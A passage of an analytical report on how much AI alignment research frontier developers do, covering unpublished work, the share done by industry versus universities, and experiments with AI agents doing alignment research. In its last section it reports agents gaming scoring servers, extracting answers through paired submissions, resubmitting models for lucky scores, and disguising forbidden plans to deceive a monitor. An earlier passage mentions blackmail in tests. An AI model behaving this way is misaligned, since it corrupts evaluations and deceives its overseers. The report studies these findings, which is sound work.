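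French-Owen and Gao don't necessarily disagree, since French-Owen was writing about safety broadly and Gao about a small part of it. If both are right, OpenAI's unpublished work is mostly about keeping current products from causing harm, and counts of narrow alignment research leave out less unpublished work than counts of all safety research do.

The accounts from Anthropic are more favourable, but they come from two unnamed employees. One said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. The other said more recently that researchers were "generally very free to publish things" but had to consider whether a result was useful enough to be worth writing up.

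Google DeepMind reportedly tightened its publication rules in 2025. "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. The company had also held back results that showed weaknesses in its own models or in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Both accounts summarise the same Financial Times article, so they are not independent evidence, and the article covered AI research in general, not alignment specifically.

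Google DeepMind replied, according to a summary on joshuaberkowitz.us, that the rules prevent wasted effort by telling researchers early what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. If it does publish that many, the index Finke used must leave out a large part of them, since it has 233 papers for about three years.

A six-month delay matters more in a fast-growing field. The number of safety papers in the conference census doubled between 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a company that releases everything six months late will always appear to have done about 30% less than it has (1 − 1/√2). If the embargo covered every safety paper from Google DeepMind, the company's 107 papers in the census would represent about 151, and the three developers' share would rise from 10% to 12%. The real effect must be smaller, because the embargo applies only to some papers.

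Many Google DeepMind staff signed contracts that forbid them to criticise the company, even after they leave. In November 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), citing The Washington Post, reported that dozens of them had joined an internal discussion of the clause. Google said it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" and didn't plan to enforce the clause against people who had left, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. It has dropped the clause from new contracts but left it in the old ones. The clause may discourage former employees from describing work that the company never released.

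Developers can also prevent outside research from being published. Strauss and colleagues note that when a company gives academics special access to its systems, it typically requires them to get its approval before publishing. A project that the company did not approve would be missing from the count of outside research.

### Reasons to withhold and reasons to publish

Many reasons for holding back safety research are harmless or even good. Writing a paper takes time, and much safety work is engineering that the people doing it don't consider new. Publishing a successful attack on a released model would help people who want to misuse it. Other reasons are commercial. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that a company might keep a method secret to remain "the only safe lab" or to be ready before its competitors if regulation tightens. It might also hide a method that works but costs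 too much to use, because people would ask why the company doesn't use it. The post states confidently that developers keep some safety research to themselves, but is much less certain about why. There is a precedent in the self-driving car industry, where people interviewed for a 2025 study regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

A commenter made a good objection to the idea that companies gain by hoarding research on catastrophic risks. Customers care whether a model will fail them, but a catastrophe would harm everyone, so a customer has little reason to pay more for a supplier that is slightly less likely to cause one. A company therefore loses little by sharing this research. The post's author replied that the two kinds of risk overlap, since a model that uses its owner's computers for unauthorised tasks is both a problem for the customer and a warning of something worse.

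If the objection is right, companies will tend to publish their research on catastrophic risks and keep secret their work on everyday reliability, which is roughly what French-Owen and Gao described at OpenAI. But bad publicity gives companies a reason not to publish research on catastrophic risks. After Anthropic reported that Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests, many news articles vilified the model, and one reader of the post thought it sad that the only company openly publishing such research was punished for it.

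Companies also have reasons to publish. Good papers attract researchers and build a reputation, and competitors can use the methods to make their own models safer. Outsiders who know what a developer has done can avoid repeating it. Companies can also share information without publishing it. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information on threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. The public description of the agreement doesn't include methods for making models safer. A paper count would miss anything the companies exchanged.

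Disclosure rules affect research less than they might appear to. Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by the end of 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which also discusses the relevant European and Californian rules. A policy sets out what a company will do if a model becomes dangerous, but the company can leave the research behind those decisions unpublished.

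### What the developers studied, and a forecast

The best study of what developers work on is *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, the review of 80 papers mentioned earlier. Delaney, Guest and Williams sorted the three developers' safety papers from January 2022 to July 2024 by topic, including those that appeared on a company's website or had a first author who worked there. Because some research stays unpublished, they also assessed whether companies had an incentive to work on each topic, and used those assessments to forecast which topics companies would neglect.

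| Topic | Papers | Share | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | 39% | No large fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | No large fall |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | No large fall |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Neglect |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | Some growth |
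| Model organisms | 1 | 1% | Neglect |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Neglect |
| Control | 0 | 0% | Some growth, if outsiders show promise |

Safety by design means building AI in a fundamentally safer way, for example with mathematical proofs of how it will behave. Multi-agent safety deals with risks that arise when AI systems interact, such as collusion.

The review considered three incentives: a company's reputation, present or future regulation, and whether the research makes its products more useful. All three favor research on human feedback, which makes chatbots much more helpful and less likely to offend people or break rules on hate speech. They give companies little reason to study model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have flaws such as deception. Training a deceptive model may alarm the public and encourage regulators to act, and a court may be more likely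 to find a company negligent if it can be shown to have known about a fault. The results also do little to improve the company's products.

Companies have a strong incentive to work on safety evaluations because regulators increasingly ask for them, but they also benefit if the tests are easy to pass. The review therefore recommended that governments and philanthropists support work on evaluations regardless of how much companies do.

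The zeros in the table result partly from the review's method. Google DeepMind had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI agents, but the review's search missed it. The review also gave each paper a single topic, so a paper on a model trained to tamper with its own rewards could be counted under power-seeking and not under model organisms.

The forecast has been wrong about model organisms, at least at Anthropic. At least seven entries on the company's blog from 2025 and 2026 use them, including one that released a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours. The review had allowed for this, since Anthropic researchers pioneered the approach and might continue whatever the incentives. Its analysis left out the values of a company's staff and leaders, which seem to have mattered at Anthropic.

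The rest of the forecast has been more accurate. Control research has grown at Anthropic since Greenblatt and others at Redwood Research developed the idea outside the company. The blog now has two entries explicitly about control and several on monitoring models that might try to evade oversight. It also has more on honesty and on removing dangerous knowledge from models. By contrast, it has only one study of agents working together. That study, from April 2026, found that teams of agents were more effective than single agents but less aligned. None of the blog's entries is clearly about safety by design. But one company's blog is a limited test, and the forecast may have been right about model organisms at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

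Outsiders don't always take up what developers neglect. Universities do most of the work on ethics and bias, but Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes problems in deployed products, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial advice. Part of the reason is that outsiders can't normally see companies' user logs, safety incident reports or internal test results. In safety by design, however, the British government has provided £59 million for research on AI with mathematical guarantees, more than twice the initial budget of the Alignment Project.

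Secrecy probably makes the topics that developers and outside researchers work on look more alike than they are. According to the review, robustness research is especially likely to stay unpublished because it can help attackers. A commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* thought the same was true of scalable oversight (helping people supervise AI on tasks they can't easily judge) because it also improves capabilities. Developers already publish heavily on robustness and on human feedback, where the review counted scalable oversight, so their full output is likely to be even more concentrated on those two topics.

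### How far unpublished work could move the inside share

The effect on the inside share depends on how secretive developers are compared with everyone else. Let I and O be the numbers of papers published inside and outside frontier developers, and let p and q be the fractions of their research that each group publishes. Then:

true inside share = (I / p) / (I / p + O / q)

The conference census gives an inside share of about 10%. Starting from there:

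| Developers publish | Inside share if outsiders publish everything | Inside share if outsiders publish half |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 18% | 10% |
| 25% | 31% | 18% |
| 10% | 53% | 36% |

For developers to be doing half of the research, the share of their work that they publish would have to be about a ninth of the share outsiders publish. Nothing in the staff accounts suggests that it is so low. Suppose OpenAI releases a quarter of its safety research, which is one reading of French-Owen's statement that "most" goes unpublished, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic release half. If outsiders published everything, developers would be doing 23% of the research. Outsiders certainly don't publish everything, so the developers' share would be lower. The UK AI Security Institute shares much of its research only with a few agencies and companies, and many student projects never become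 papers.

Headcounts are a useful check because they include safety researchers whether or not they publish. In the previous section, the highest estimate of the share of researchers working inside frontier developers was 41%, and a fairer comparison gave 27%. Including unpublished work could raise the developers' share of research above those figures only if their staff produce much more per person than researchers elsewhere.

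Unpublished research is weaker support for the view that developers produce the most influential work. An unpublished result can make a company's own models safer, but outsiders can check or build on only the little that researchers share informally. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each solve the same problem in secret, their work counts as three pieces of research in the formula, even though the rest of the field learns nothing from it.

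## Whether alignment follows the rest of machine learning towards industry

Companies now build nearly all leading AI models, but universities still write most AI papers, and industry's share of papers has grown much more slowly than its share of models. Published alignment research looks closer to the pattern for papers than to the pattern for models. The exceptions are work on very large or unreleased models, and the training that makes a new model behave as intended, which companies already do almost entirely themselves.

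### What Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found

The best-known account of industry's rise is a 2023 paper in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. Ahmed and Thompson gave its main results again in Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research?*:

| Industry's share of | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Papers at ten leading conferences (any industry author) | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
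| The largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Leading results on 20 benchmarks, alone or with universities | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |
| New AI doctorates | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |

Industry's share of the largest models rose by almost eight percentage points a year and its share of doctorates by about three, but its share of papers rose by less than one. The paper figure is also on the high side, because it counts every paper with at least one industry-affiliated author.

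Ahmed and Thompson attribute industry's lead to data, skilled people and computing power. In 2021, companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than universities'. Google spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind in 2019, roughly what US federal agencies spent or planned to spend on AI in 2021. Canada's national research computing service could meet only a fifth of academics' demand for GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models.

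Ahmed and Thompson also doubt that AI will settle into the usual division of labour, with basic research at universities and product development at companies. Eastwood's *Study*, an article for MIT's business school, reports Thompson's comparison with drug research, where universities can afford to look for new targets and companies pay for the clinical trials. In AI, basic research and product development overlap. The transformer came out of basic research at Google, and companies used it in their models almost at once. If Ahmed and Thompson are right, the companies with the largest models should come to dominate basic research too, and their share of papers should have kept rising after 2020.

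### Models and papers since 2020

Industry's share of notable AI models has grown. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them (91.6%) without a university partner, and universities built one on their own. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or high citation counts. Universities may well train many others that don't meet those criteria.

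The figures for papers are almost the reverse, with companies accounting for 11.5% of AI publications in 2024 and universities for 68.1%. The 11.5% isn't directly comparable with the 38% in the *Science* paper, which counts every paper with a company author at ten selective conferences. Stanford HAI's figure covers about 258,000 English-language publications, only a quarter of them from conferences. Its sector shares add up to 100%, so a joint paper can't raise industry's share without lowering another sector's.

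The 7.1% that Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives for industry in 2023 isn't good evidence of a trend, because both editions leave out publications whose authors have no known affiliation, and these became much more common. Publications with no known country rose from 21% of the total in 2023 to 39% in 2024. If the same publications also lack a sector, universities' recorded output fell by about a third in one year, from roughly 164,000 publications to 107,000. A real decline of that size isn't credible, and Stanford HAI thinks the jump in unknowns probably reflects changes in the database.

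Comparing figures within one edition is safer. In the 2025 edition, universities' share of AI publications hardly changed, from 85.9% in 2013 to 84.9% in 2023, while companies were taking over model building.

Companies' share of the most-cited AI papers has fallen since 2022. Stanford HAI lists the 100 most-cited AI papers from each year and credits industry with 17 in 2021, 19 in 2022, seven in 2023 and six in 2024. These counts exclude papers that companies wrote with universities, which is why Google alone can have seven papers on the 2024 list. Including the joint papers raises the totals to 48 for 2021, 54 for 2022 and 32 for 2023.

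The latest lists are provisional because papers take years to collect citations. All the papers on one list have had about the same time, though, so the lag matters only if company papers gain citations at a different speed from others. They probably gain them faster, because big companies' papers get more publicity. In that case the 2024 list overstates industry's share, and the number of company papers on it could later fall below six.

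A better reason for caution is that the citation data come from OpenAlex, the index in which Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and Meta's on Llama 2 were among the most-cited publications of 2023, but a similar report that appears only on a company's website could be missing from the list however many people cite it. Stanford HAI explains the fall differently, saying that many company labs now publish less often or disclose less when they do.

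### Where new doctorates go

New AI doctorates did turn back towards universities between 2022 and 2024, though Stanford's summary describes the change wrongly. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the web version, states that the share going to industry "stayed flat" and that academia took all of the growth. The chart in the education chapter of the full report shows that the number going to industry was flat and the share fell:

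| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 219 |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 362 |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 388 |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 442 |

According to Stanford HAI, the share of doctorates going into industry peaked at 77% in 2022 and fell to 65% in 2024. Academia took 66 of the 80 additional doctorates. The figures cover only the United States and Canada, and they are small enough that a few dozen people choosing differently would have erased the change.

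Newer data suggest that the turn may already be over. Stanford's numbers come from an annual survey by the Computing Research Association, which has since published another year of results. The association's *Doctoral Programs* covers doctorates in all of computing, with AI and machine learning the largest specialty. Among graduates of American universities, industry's share fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then recovered to 61.4% in 2025. Academia's share dropped from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025. The 2025 graduates finished in the 2024–25 academic year, according to the association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, and departments didn't know where 28% of them had gone, so some of the swing could come from which graduates the departments managed to trace.

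Companies can hire most PhD graduates and still produce less than half of the papers, because researchers publish less once they join. Education Research Report's *Universities Are Struggling to Keep AI Talent* (2026) summarises a study that followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. Those who moved to industry published less and patented more. The top 1% of publishing scientists in industry earned $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap that had grown fivefold since 2001.

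### Research on language models

Most recent alignment research is about large language models, so research on those models is a closer comparison than AI research as a whole. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found 503 papers on language models from 2019 and 7,109 from 2024 in the proceedings of 77 computer science conferences. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon published the most in the early years, and Google ranked first or second every year until 2023. By 2024, universities such as Tsinghua, Zhejiang and Nanyang Technological University had overtaken these companies.

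This change in the ranking of the ten most productive institutions doesn't necessarily mean that industry's share changed. A company can publish more every year and still be overtaken. The early ranking may also have exaggerated industry's importance, because company research is concentrated in a few large labs while academic research is spread over hundreds of universities. Universities together could have written most of the papers even when Google was at the top.

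*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the best source for totals by sector. Foundation models are large models that people adapt to many uses, and language models are the main example. The team collected about 6,500 papers on them from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024 and credited each paper to its senior author's institution. Universities accounted for 4,851 papers and companies for 1,425, or 22% of the total. The sample includes about 600 papers that were rejected by or withdrawn from one conference. Even if all of those came from universities, industry's share of the accepted papers would be only 24%.

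Google and Microsoft each had more papers than any university. But the average company in the sample published 8.7 papers and the average university 7.9, and there were nearly four times as many universities. Universities produce most of the research because there are so many of them, and the same is true of safety research.

### Company money and joint papers

Companies can also influence other people's research by funding it or taking part in it. Both kinds of involvement seem to have peaked around 2020. Across ten AI conferences, Gnewuch found company funding acknowledged in 4% of papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022, when the data end. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* found that the share of joint papers at two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, was steady until 2017, peaked in 2020 or 2021, and then declined until the data end in 2023.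 Academics led most of these joint papers.

The 38% in the *Science* paper is also a 2020 figure. If companies' involvement in published research peaked then, extending the earlier trend to the present will overestimate industry's current share.

The evidence for the "Greater Insularity" in the title of Gnewuch's paper is weak. Papers with public or nonprofit funding, and papers with no funding, favour their own group even more than company-funded papers do.

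Gnewuch also reports that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded ones. These percentages exaggerate the difference. Each is the group's h-index divided by its number of papers, where an h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each. The h-index normally grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this calculation favours small groups, and there were five times as many papers with other funding as with company funding. The median number of citations is a fairer comparison. It was 86 for company-funded papers, about twice the 44 for papers with other funding.

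Company ties may be more common in research on AI's social effects. Gnewuch cites an earlier study in which 59% of papers on ethical and societal questions in top AI journals had at least one author with financial ties to big technology companies. A financial tie is much looser than a job, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the research companies produce.

### How alignment compares

All of these studies measure industry as a whole, and frontier developers are only part of it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released 38 of the notable models of 2025, or 40%, while industry as a whole released 91.6%. Alibaba released 11, almost as many as Google. The difference is even greater for joint research. Of the 1,919 joint papers at AAAI and IJCAI, Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba each had more than 500 and Google had 57. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the ten companies with the most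 joint papers.

The nearest available figures for safety research are these:

| Measure | Industry, AI in general | Industry, safety research | Frontier developers, safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 22% of foundation-model papers | No reliable figure for the whole field | About 10% of conference papers |
| Highly cited papers | At least 32 of the top 100 for 2023 | About 4% (Google and Microsoft only) | About 2% (Google only) |
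| People | 65% of new AI doctorates in 2024 | 26% of listed researchers | 14% of listed researchers |
| Models | 92% of notable models | No separate count | No separate count |

Safety research looks less concentrated in industry than the rest of AI in this table, but the columns use different samples and rules. For instance, the doctorate figures cover one year's graduates, while the figures for listed researchers cover everyone in post. The safety figures for highly cited papers cover the top tenth of articles, a much larger group than the top 100.

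The closest thing to a like-for-like comparison gives the opposite result. Strauss and colleagues cover the same five companies and six American universities throughout, and the companies have 30% of the papers on generative AI as a whole and 37% of those on safety. These figures only measure the companies' share relative to those six universities.

Published safety research shows little sign of moving towards industry. In the conference census, the share of papers with any link to a known safety organisation, including developers, has roughly halved. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had about the same share of listed researchers in 2025 as in 2022.

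Much alignment work never becomes a paper, though, and this practical work has already followed model building into industry. Before a company releases a chatbot, its staff train the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, then test whether the training worked. Whoever builds the model normally does this, even if the method came from a university. Universities built only one of the notable models of 2025 on their own, so companies must have done nearly all the alignment training on such models, either alone or in partnership.

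### Which alignment work needs large models

Research on how pre-training, a model's initial training, affects its behaviour is the most likely to follow model building into industry. Examples include studies of whether removing dangerous material from the training data makes a model safer, and whether deception becomes more common as models grow. In Hao and colleagues' sample, only papers on pre-training used significantly more GPUs. Outsiders can run such experiments on small models, but they can't be sure that the results hold for the largest ones.

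Other work needs access to a particular company's model, which computing power can't replace, such as testing an unreleased model or studying records of how people use a released one. Companies published few of the details that outsiders would need to reconstruct 2025's notable models, and released 80 of the 95 without their training code. Stanford HAI notes that this makes it harder for outside researchers to reproduce results and check safety claims. Research that depends on access will concentrate in frontier developers, not in industry generally, because an engineering firm such as Bosch has no more access to an unreleased Anthropic model than a university does. A public computing centre wouldn't change that, but a developer could by giving outsiders access, as some have done with government institutes.

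Much of the rest, including interpretability, unlearning and many studies of robustness, needs only a model that researchers can download. The accepted papers in the foundation-model study used a median of four GPUs, and they used Meta's downloadable Llama models most often. Only 13% were about pre-training. Nearly half were about models already in use, a category that the team defined to include safety and alignment. This helps explain how universities can write most of the papers while companies build nearly all the models.

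This research probably takes more computing power than the figure of four GPUs suggests. Only about one paper in six stated the number of GPUs used. For 46% of the 140 papers where the team could compare the published number with the author's own account, the researchers had used more GPUs than they reported, often for experiments they left out of the paper. The sample also excludes projects that academics never started because they lacked the hardware.

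Institutions with more computing power also tended to publish more-cited papers, although this could partly reflect their reputation. Companies could therefore produce the best-known results on a topic such as interpretability even if outsiders continue to write most of the papers.

Tests of how a released model behaves need even less hardware, because researchers can pay to use the model. Paid access through a programming interface was the most common form of release in 2025, covering 45 of the 95 notable models. Independent checks might still be expensive because, as Thompson told Eastwood, one way to audit a company's model for fairness is to build another model to compare it with. Having to train that second model would be a real obstacle, but auditors can often use a downloadable one instead.

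Theoretical work needs the least computing power, and some evidence suggests it has stayed outside industry. Gnewuch found that papers with public or nonprofit funding drew more on theoretical research than company-funded papers did. Mathematical work on alignment could still move into companies if they hire the people who do it. Ahmed worries that as researchers leave for industry, universities will have fewer people to train the next generation, which would affect a theory group as much as one that needs thousands of GPUs.

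## What AI agents have done in alignment research, and at what cost

People did almost all of the research counted so far. In 2026 AI agents began to do some of it, and Anthropic published two experiments in which teams of agents proposed ideas, ran tests and decided what to try next. In both, the agents scored better than the human researchers they were compared with, at a small fraction of the cost per hour. But a computer could score every attempt at these problems, which isn't the case for much of alignment research.

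### Learning from a weak teacher

The April 2026 experiment dealt with weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are, which nobody can test directly yet. Researchers use a stand-in. A small, weak model plays the part of the human supervisor and labels training examples, with many mistakes, and a stronger model (the student) trains on those labels. The aim is for the student to end up better than its teacher. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

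PGR = (student trained on the teacher's labels − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

Each term is a score on the same test. Suppose the teacher gets 60% right, and the student would get 80% after training on correct labels. If the student gets 75% after training on the teacher's labels, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

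In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models, a Qwen teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a Qwen student with 4 billion, to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction. The agents shared code and findings through a forum and could submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR. They reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

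The people and the agents didn't compete on equal terms. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' time. They were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test.

Tasks the agents hadn't seen are a fairer test of the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 on judging computer code. The second-best method had a PGR of 0.75 on maths and worsened performance on code.

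The agents also tried to game the score. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others trained the same model from many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest. One agent extracted correct answers from the scoring server by submitting its predictions twice, with one answer changed, and seeing which version scored higher. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this. They disqualified the entries they caught, but limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limits were very tight.

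The researchers applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the gain was only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account calls this the agents' most effective method. The technical report gives it a PGR of 0.78 and describes another with 0.93, so the best method may never have been tested in production. The researchers partly blame the failure on their own simple way of reading the model's preferences. They also warn that agents tend to exploit quirks of the particular models and data they work with.

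### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026) gave the agents the more practical job of training ten common faults out of small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). An earlier version of the title, which appeared in the discussion of credit, used "reliably" instead of "well-characterized", but the new wording fits the results better.

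For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They started from other agents' survey of published methods. An agent picked a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train the model, and a separate program scored the result. The agents never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. A monitor, also running on Claude, read their code to enforce the rules.

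The score was the "safety headroom closed":

headroom closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

This measure has the same form as the PGR, but the top of the scale is a perfect score. A model that goes from 60% to 70% has closed a quarter of its headroom. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean across them, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

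On the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve, the best method achieved 82% of the possible improvement for deception but only about 26% for sycophancy. For each of the ten faults, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The methods also outperformed the untrained models in nearly all comparisons under Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios to provoke another into misbehaving.

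Much of this success depended on people choosing several good benchmarks for each fault. When a team of agents had only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in a document that the model is reading), its best method closed 71% of the headroom on that benchmark. The same method closed 2% of the headroom on a second prompt-injection benchmark, and on a third it made performance worse by 12% of the headroom.

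The methods reduced general capability more than the claim that they "largely" preserve it suggests. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's scores in general knowledge, maths or following instructions. Even so, the instruction-following score fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods passed because the tests were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points.

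The 28 paid researchers mentioned earlier provided the human comparison, with 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. They averaged two and a half years of experience in AI safety and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

This comparison was also uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had to write down an idea without testing it, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault and learned from each score. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. People who could run their idea once and fix what went wrong would surely have done better. The result is good evidence that agents can search through methods cheaply, but weaker evidence that their ideas are better than an expert's.

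In the study, agents did about as well in the 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in the 30 that began with a researcher's proposal. Giving five agents different human ideas about jailbreaks didn't help either, because after about 20 methods they had gone back to the same approach.

In April, by contrast, different starting directions had helped a great deal. Without them, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, although they still reached almost three times the human score. One likely reason for the difference is that every August team began by surveying the literature, which gave even the unguided agents many human ideas to draw on. People had also chosen the faults and benchmarks. The August result therefore suggests that agents may not need an expert's first idea once experts have defined the problem.

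The study also came closer to production use than the April one. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. With the best one, which used only 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. In this trial, though, the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so 65% probably overstates how well its solution worked. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

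There was less detected cheating than in April. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to deceive the reviewer. The study's reported results exclude all the flagged methods.

### Choosing which experiments to run

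Both experiments allowed the agents many cheap attempts, so they could have succeeded through volume rather than good judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested judgement more directly with eight AI research tasks, one of which involved making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested only designed experiments and interpreted the results, as did the 24 human experts, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100 GPU for up to 40 hours.

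The main measure is a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed to reach a score / GPU hours the model needed to reach it

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) measured against the best human attempt at each task, a demanding comparison. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Most of the recent progress has been in reaching a good result sooner.

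The tasks were deliberately easy to score, and the models did worse when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them and gave only a general description of the goal. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and the experts never tried the harder version, so they might have done worse too.

None of the 540 model submissions examined contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. The strongest experts and Claude Fable 5.1 differed more clearly in how they dealt with luck. Those experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. An agent that can't tell a real gain from a lucky one will produce many false leads, especially if it runs hundreds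 of experiments.

### What an agent-hour costs

The $22 an hour in the April experiment covers both inference (the use of Claude) and the computing power to train the models. The $4 an hour in the August paper covers only inference. That $4 is comparable to the $150 an hour that the study's researchers were paid, since neither figure includes GPUs, but it isn't the full cost of an hour of research.

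| Experiment | Agents' cost | What it covers | Human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, April | $22 an hour | Inference and training | Not given |
| Chen and colleagues, August | $4 an hour | Inference only | $150 an hour, pay only |
| Jaffe and Sherburn, October | $282 a run | Inference and GPU time | $9,123 a run, including pay |

GPUs can cost more than the agents. In addition to their main study, Chen and colleagues ran two week-long searches on larger models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each search used 12 agents, each with eight H100s. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume for an H100, each agent's GPUs would cost $20 an hour, on top of $4 for inference. Each search would therefore cost about $48,000, including $40,000 for GPUs but not the cost of the computers that scored the results.

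None of these figures includes the human work of setting up the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each TasteVal task took about 30 hours to design and build. For the August study, people also had to choose and check the benchmarks, which included reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate benchmark.

### Research that is hard to check

Scores like these exist for only part of alignment research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much of the rest consists of tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically unreliable. One example is deciding how much an honesty test on today's models reveals about a more capable one. All four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute.

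They worry about a plan in which each generation of AI helps show that the next is safe. The plan ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the new model is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. They argue that this assessment could be convincing but badly wrong, even if the agents doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone.

Alignment research done by agents could go wrong because individual results contain mistakes that nobody notices. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people can spot. Agents also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might give a file a name from which the model can tell it's being tested. Agents also produce so much research that reviewers may have to rush.

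Alignment research by AI agents could also go wrong when every result is sound on its own terms. Suppose ten papers each support the claim that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but 10% if they all rely on the same assumption and it has a 10% chance of being false. Papers by copies of the same model are likely to share assumptions, some of which may be hard to find.

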